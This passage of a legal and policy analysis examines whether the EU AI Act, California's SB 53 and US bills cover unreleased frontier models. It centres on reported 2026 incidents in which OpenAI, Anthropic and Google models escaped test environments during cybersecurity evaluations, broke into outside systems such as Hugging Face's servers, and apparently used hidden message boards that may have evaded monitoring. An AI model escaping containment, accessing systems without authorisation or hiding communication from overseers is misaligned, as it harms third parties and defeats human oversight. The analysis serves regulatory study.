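But training methods also improve each year, so developers can reach a given level of ability with less compute, and more models with worrying abilities fall below any fixed threshold. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would free providers of outdated models from duties they may not need, but it would also leave more of the efficient and distilled models uncovered.

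The law's purpose determines which effect matters more. If legislators want to monitor whichever developers are at the frontier, the threshold should rise as the frontier advances. If they want to stop models from helping people build biological weapons, the threshold should fall, because that help doesn't become less dangerous once better models exist. The EU could avoid some of this conflict by raising the automatic threshold and designating capable models below it more readily. This would work only if the AI Office tested models that developers weren't required to report.

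Members of the US Congress have proposed rules that give more weight to the developer's finances, though none had become law by early December 2026. Rep. Trahan's office's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) sets out a tier for large developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in spending, and a tier for very large developers that raises these figures to $5 billion and $10 billion. These tiers would cover a laboratory with high spending and modest revenue, but not one with no revenue yet. PolicyRisk's *HR 9925* describes a bill with the same tiers that keeps the 10²⁶ computing threshold for models and lets a federal official raise the company thresholds, with a review at least every two years. The summary doesn't mention a power to lower them.

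Another federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would add a revenue threshold even for ordinary frontier developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A company below that threshold could train a model of any size without counting as a frontier developer.

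## Unreleased models and the 2026 testing incidents

A developer that trains a model far above every computing-power threshold can still argue that the EU AI Act doesn't apply to the model because the developer has never released it. That argument became important in 2026, when several models got into other organisations' computers while companies were testing them.

### What happened

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model. OpenAI later wrote in a technical report that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident" (quoted in Andrš,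 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*).

OpenAI's models left their test environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages, according to Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026). Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations over the summer. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026).

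The AI Act fits such cases badly because it borrows its main terms from EU product safety law. That law mostly starts to apply when somebody supplies a product, and ordinary products can't leave the factory by themselves.

### The case that the Act doesn't apply

| Provision | What it says | Systems or models? |
|---|---|---|
| "Placing on the market", Article 3(9) | First making something available on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free | Both |
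| "Putting into service", Article 3(11) | Supplying something for first use, to a deployer or "for own use in the Union" | Systems only |
| Article 3(63) | Excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release | Models |
| Article 2(6) | Excludes anything developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development | Both |
| Article 2(8) | Excludes research, testing and development before something reaches the market or enters service | Both |

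Under Article 2(1), the Act applies to companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market. If OpenAI's researchers run an experimental model on its own computers in the United States, OpenAI hasn't supplied that model to anyone in Europe. OpenAI therefore seems to have none of the Act's model duties for that model, such as assessing systemic risk and reporting serious incidents.

OpenAI has a second argument under Article 3(63), which excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" from the definition of a general-purpose AI model. A model outside that definition can't be a general-purpose model with systemic risk, however capable it is. Article 2(8) also excludes the testing itself from the Act.

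Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, concludes that the main model in the Hugging Face case fell outside these definitions, but acknowledges that the extent of the provider's duties is open to argument. Constantin reports that lawyers think the research exemption excludes testing from the Act.

Oddly, a developer that keeps a model for itself may be exempt permanently, while one that plans to release an equally capable model next month is exempt only until then. The word "before" in Article 3(63) could be read to assume a later release, so that the exclusion protects a prototype on its way to customers but not a model that its developer means to keep. That reading would change little, because a company that never releases a model also never places it on the market in the ordinary sense.

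### The case from internal use

Companies often use a model internally long before releasing it. In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2026) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release. He also cites a spring 2026 estimate that the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones.

Pistillo's main argument for covering such models has four steps:

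1. A company that wants to get useful work out of a model connects it to other software, such as its code and computing resources. The result is an AI system.
2. When the company gives this system to its own staff, it puts the system into service "for own use".
3. Recital 97 states that if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".
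4. The duties for general-purpose models therefore apply.

The first step is sound. A model that can break into a company's servers must have had tools, so it was almost certainly part of a system.

The second step depends on the words "in the Union". The step works if an AI company lets its staff in Dublin or Paris use an internal coding agent, but it seems to fail if only researchers in California can use the model. Pistillo acknowledges that nobody knows how courts will interpret the phrase.

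The third step is weaker still because it rests on a recital. The Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret a law's articles but has repeatedly held that they can't override those articles. Article 2(1) applies the Act to companies that put *systems* into service but has no equivalent wording for *models*. The omission looks deliberate, although Pistillo suggests legislators may have thought recital 97 made such wording unnecessary.

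He also considers whether "in the course of a commercial activity" could include any use in a company's own business, as it does in the EU's deforestation regulation. Using a model internally would then count as placing it on the market, without relying on recital 97. He finds this less persuasive because it would erase most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

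His argument from consequences is better. If the Act covered AI systems that companies use internally but not the general-purpose models inside them, it would apply in full to an internal tool built on a weak, specialised model and only in part to one built on the company's most powerful model. That would be a strange choice for legislators worried about large-scale risk, but it is a possible one, and a court can't add words to Article 2(1) just because the result would be more sensible.

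The Act can also cover internal *systems* if their deployer is in the EU or if someone uses their output there, for example if an American laboratory sent its European staff research that an internal system produced. This coverage alone adds little, because a coding assistant isn't on the high-risk list and its provider would have hardly any duties beyond AI literacy. The important duties here come from the Act's rules on models.

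### What recital 97 says next

*Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, continues with three sentences that are hard to reconcile.

The legislators first exempt a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes that aren't essential for supplying a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. They then say that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". They immediately add that the definition shouldn't cover models used before release "for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping activities".

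Someone who wants the Act to apply will stress the word "always", while an opponent will argue that "always" is irrelevant because a research model isn't a general-purpose model. The sentences fit together best if "always" cancels only the exemption for internal processes. The Act would then cover a systemic-risk model that staff use for everyday work, but not a model that exists only for experiments.

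The phrase "sole purpose" appears in the recital but not in Article 3(63), which mentions only models "used for" research. A company could argue that a model that writes code for its next model is being used for research and is therefore excluded. The recital seems meant to cover only a model that researchers are still developing. Otherwise a laboratory could exempt its most capable model by using it to build a more capable one, which is the use that worries many researchers most.

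The European Commission partly supports applying the EU AI Act to internal use. Its examples of placing a model on the market, as summarised in Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, include using the model in internal processes that are essential for a product or service, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that trains or checks a company's commercial chatbot could well meet that test.

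It is less clear whether a break-in meets the test. If a model copies people's personal data, it has affected their rights. But a company can't plan around a rule that starts to cover its model on the day the model steals something. The test makes more sense if it refers to what the company uses the model for, such as assessing job applicants.

### Science, testing and the real world

Under Article 2(6), a system or model is exempt if its developer built it and put it into service solely for scientific research and development. The Act doesn't define that phrase, so Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals law, which distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products. That law limits scientific research to work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year.

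Applied to AI, the distinction would exempt a small model that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the behaviour, but not a system that finds ways to train commercial models on fewer chips. Pistillo raises objections to his own analogy. Some pure science is enormous, such as the particle collider at CERN, and EU data protection law treats even privately funded technological development as scientific research. A discovery about how models learn can also soon end up in a product.

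If OpenAI's staff also used the model to develop products, science wasn't its sole purpose, even though OpenAI described it as a "research model."

Pistillo reads Article 2(8) as excluding work done before a model enters service inside or outside the company. On that reading, the exclusion covered the cybersecurity test unless OpenAI's staff were already using the research model for their work in July. The Act is therefore least likely to cover a powerful model during its earliest tests, when its developer knows least about what it can do.

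The same article excepts "testing in real world conditions" from the research exclusion, but this exception doesn't apply to OpenAI's test, even though the models reached real companies. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to collect data and check that the system complies with the Act. OpenAI intended its test to stay inside a closed environment, so the models' contact with those companies was an accident rather than an arranged trial.

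The exception fits the Gemini case slightly better. Soares reports that the model found information online during the test, so it evidently had some access to the real internet. But Google was measuring the model's hacking ability, not its compliance with the AI Act. Even if the exception applied, removing the exclusion wouldn't create a duty. An authority would still have to show that the company had placed the model on the market.

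### When the duties begin

The Commission told Soares that providers must assess and reduce an advanced model's systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, so on this view the duty applies before the model is released.

The Commission's statement explains when duties begin for a model that the Act covers, but not which models the Act covers. Pistillo warns against confusing the two questions. If a company starts training a model in March and releases it in Europe in December, its duties may have begun in March, but the December release is what brings the model under the Act. If the company never releases the model, it is unclear what would bring it under the Act.

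The Commission hasn't clarified this. It had promised that the AI Office would explain how the duties apply during development, but Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) found no significant explanation in the final guidelines, where every example concerned a model on the EU market. In its FAQ, the Commission says that a provider must notify it within two weeks of a model reaching the systemic-risk threshold, or of learning that it will, which can be months before release. But it also describes the duty there as covering models "to be placed on the EU market".

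Another route may be the most useful in practice. The Commission's guidelines treat later development that builds on the same large pre-training run as part of a single model's lifecycle. According to Huxiu, companies seldom train a frontier model from scratch and normally improve an existing one. If a research model grew out of the same run as a model that Europeans can buy, the Commission could say that the company has already placed the research model on the market.

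A company might object that a research version with new abilities and weaker safeguards is a different thing from the chatbot it sells. Outsiders would also find it hard to check which models share an origin. But this route avoids the problems with recital 97 and fits how companies build models.

| Model | Does the Act probably cover it? | Weakest point in the case for coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Released model that its provider is testing again | Yes | None of importance |
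| Model awaiting release in the EU | Yes, if the Commission is right about pre-training | Articles 2(8) and 3(63) exclude development before release |
| Research version built on the same pre-training run as a released model | Arguably | Only the guidelines treat the two as one model |
| Internal model that European staff use every day | Arguably | The argument relies on a recital |
| Separate model that a company uses only for experiments in the United States | Probably not | The company supplies nothing in the EU |

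Andrš argues that companies can't assume that keeping a model in-house puts it outside the Act. The table supports that caution, since there is a reasonable case that the Act covers three of the four unreleased models listed. The last row still leaves a gap, and OpenAI's model may belong there because it has been described as "internal-only". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that experts haven't settled how the AI Office can use its powers when a company is still testing a model.

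### Which incidents a company has to report

Even if the Act covers a model, its provider has to report only a "serious incident". Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to report such incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. Filing a report doesn't count as admitting wrongdoing.

As DLA Piper (2025) sets out, Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

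- someone's death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

One result is enough. The firm adds that many of the terms are vague or undefined.

Nobody died in the Hugging Face case, and a platform for sharing AI models isn't obviously critical infrastructure. The case fits the definition more easily if the intruding models reached personal data, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. Damaged servers or stolen files might count as serious harm to property, but the Act doesn't specify whether "property" includes data.

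In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that later ones may not be. OpenAI told the AI Office about it. Because GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, played a part, this incident is easier to bring under the Act than one caused by an unreleased model alone. The next incident may involve only a model that nobody outside the company has used. The company could then rely on arguments about research and market placement before anyone considered how bad the damage was.

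California's SB 53 uses a different term, "critical safety incident", and sets a much higher bar for most kinds of harm. It covers four situations:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
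- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't include tests designed to bring out such behaviour.

The table applies both definitions to some invented events. It assumes that each law covers the model.

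| Event | EU "serious incident" | California "critical safety incident" |
|---|---|---|
| A model breaks into a company and copies customers' personal data | Probably | No, unless it also deceived its developer in the way described |
| A model wipes a factory's computers and causes €50 million in damage | Yes, if this is harm to property | The same |
| A model disables a hospital's network and a patient dies | Yes | Yes, if the developer had lost control |
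| A model hides its activity from its developer's monitoring but never leaves the building | No | Possibly |
| A model enters an outside network, and staff stop it before it does any damage | Probably not | The same as for the first event |

California's definition would exclude most of what happened in 2026, since nobody was hurt and no known loss came near $1 billion. Only the provision on deception has much chance of applying. According to Huxiu, OpenAI's report listed unauthorised communication among the models' misbehaviours, and outside experts found that staff had already noticed hidden message boards in the spring. If the models used the boards to avoid monitoring, that could count as deceiving the developer, since a hacking test isn't designed to bring out deception. But the state would also have to show that the behaviour demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk.

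Each law therefore misses something that the other covers. The European definition requires a harmful result, so it leaves out near misses, even though they can warn regulators before harm occurs. The Californian definition can cover a warning sign without any damage but leaves out a €50 million loss. A combined definition could make any unauthorised entry into someone else's systems reportable, whatever the damage. This rule would be easy to apply because the victim's logs would normally show whether a model had got in.

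The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models already partly does this. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it, and Soares notes that signatories have promised to report cyber incidents and to reassess their risks after serious ones.

### Internal use under the American state laws

California's SB 53 applies once a company starts training a large enough model, even if the company never releases it. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk "resulting from the internal use" of their frontier models. They must also send the state summaries of those assessments, normally every three months.

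This wording covers a model that writes code for its own developer, whether or not the company ever plans to sell it. Pistillo needs most of a chapter to work through the same question under European law, where the answer depends on how a court interprets a recital.

Although the law requires a company to explain how it handles the risk, it doesn't set a standard that the company's test environments must meet. Other duties still apply only when a model is released. A developer has to publish a report on a new model only when it makes the model available to third parties, and lending a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation doesn't count. A break-in costing a few million dollars also falls far short of a catastrophic risk, so a company could reasonably leave minor escapes out of its framework.

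Illinois's law expressly mentions the development of a model, as a Huxiu article emphasises, but its main disclosure duties also begin with deployment. The annual audits may matter more, since an auditor can check whether a company follows its own rules on internal use. New York modelled its amended RAISE Act closely on California's law.

### What the AI Office has done

The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (2026) explains that the Office can demand documents, arrange independent evaluations and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. The enforcement unit has 36 people, according to The Next Web.

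At the end of August, the Commission confirmed that the Office had sent its first formal requests for information. The requests went to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Soares reports that they covered protection against security threats, independent outside testing and monitoring after release. Constantin adds that one of the security questions was whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

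The Office can ask OpenAI that question without proving that the Act covers the research model. OpenAI is already a provider because it sells other models in Europe, and the Act requires it to keep those secure. The Office may still learn a good deal from the answers about how the company contains its experiments.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. According to Constantin's summary of the report, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. This matches the Office's stated approach of starting with informal dialogue and using its legal powers if that fails.

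Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required on the RubyGems incident. If so, the Commission must think the Act can cover an escape from a test. It hasn't publicly explained whether it thinks the Act applied because the models involved were already on the market or because the Act also covers unreleased models. Only the second explanation would bring a model like the one in the Hugging Face case under the Act.

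No fine or order over any of these incidents had become public by early December 2026. An order might also achieve less than it seems, because the Office's strongest power is to take a model off the EU market, which has no effect on a model that was never on it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a provider can also say it has shut down the model and now uses another. He would rather know which powers can stop the next incident.

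The Commission says the EU already has "everything in place". Brando Benifei, who negotiated the Act for the European Parliament, also thinks the Office has the powers it needs, but he wants it to have more staff, expertise and political support. He described its strongest powers as applying to dangerous models "placed on the EU market", which doesn't settle whether the Office can use them on unreleased models.

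### Harmless experiments and narrower wordings

The research exclusions exist for a good reason, because without them a doctoral student would have to document a model that she trains on Monday and deletes on Friday. The paperwork could also discourage experiments that make later models safer. Pistillo describes experiments in which researchers give a model a hidden goal and then practise finding it, or build a simple model so that they can trace its calculations.

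This is a convincing objection to covering all research, but few people propose that. The duties in dispute apply to models with systemic risk, and hardly any students can afford the computing power to train one. A company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run can also afford to document how it contains the model.

The objection still partly applies to the big laboratories, where researchers may test dozens of versions of a large model in a week. A full risk assessment for each version would slow them down, and most versions would add no new danger. A sensible rule would therefore focus on how the company runs its tests instead of treating each version as a product.

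Pandit wants regulators to specify which precautions they can demand, possibly including limits on a model's internet access until its developer has fixed a safety problem. A Huxiu article predicts that lawmakers will create a category of "quasi-provider" for companies that have duties while training and testing a model they haven't released. Those duties would include monitoring the model's written reasoning, isolating test networks with two separate barriers and reporting cyber incidents. Benifei prefers clearer rules and deterrent fines to any ban on research.

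Following the chemicals law that Pistillo uses for comparison, legislators could limit the research exclusion to work "under controlled conditions", meaning that the developer has taken measures to protect outsiders. This would still exempt a student's model on a disconnected computer, without any paperwork, but not a powerful hacking agent with a route to the open internet.

Such a condition would have to be based on the precautions a laboratory takes, not on whether a model escapes. If any escape proved that conditions weren't controlled, a laboratory that took good precautions would still lose its exemption if it was unlucky, and a careless one would keep it until an escape happened. The condition would also need a separate duty to report escapes, because even good precautions sometimes fail.

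### Making developers pay for the damage

A law can also leave research unrestricted but make developers responsible for its effects on other people. In the United States, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. One Republican backs the draft, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

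With the word "unintended", the draft takes the opposite approach to the Texas law, which bans only what a developer means to do. The draft's approach fits the 2026 incidents much better, because nobody at OpenAI wanted its models to attack Hugging Face. It also makes the release date less important, since a break-in harms the victim equally whether or not the model was for sale.

Gori notes that under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. That defence makes sense if a thief steals a crate of faulty kettles. Gori asks whether a company whose model got out by itself should only have to say that it didn't want this to happen, or whether authorities should examine what the company did to prevent it.

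The Hugging Face case illustrates a weakness of liability, which depends on victims being willing and able to pursue a claim. Huxiu reports that Hugging Face didn't publicly seek to hold OpenAI responsible and worked with it to repair the damage. That was probably a sound business decision for a technology company with its own security team and a long relationship with OpenAI. A small hospital might want compensation but be unable to tell whose model had been in its network, unless the law also required the developer to report the escape.
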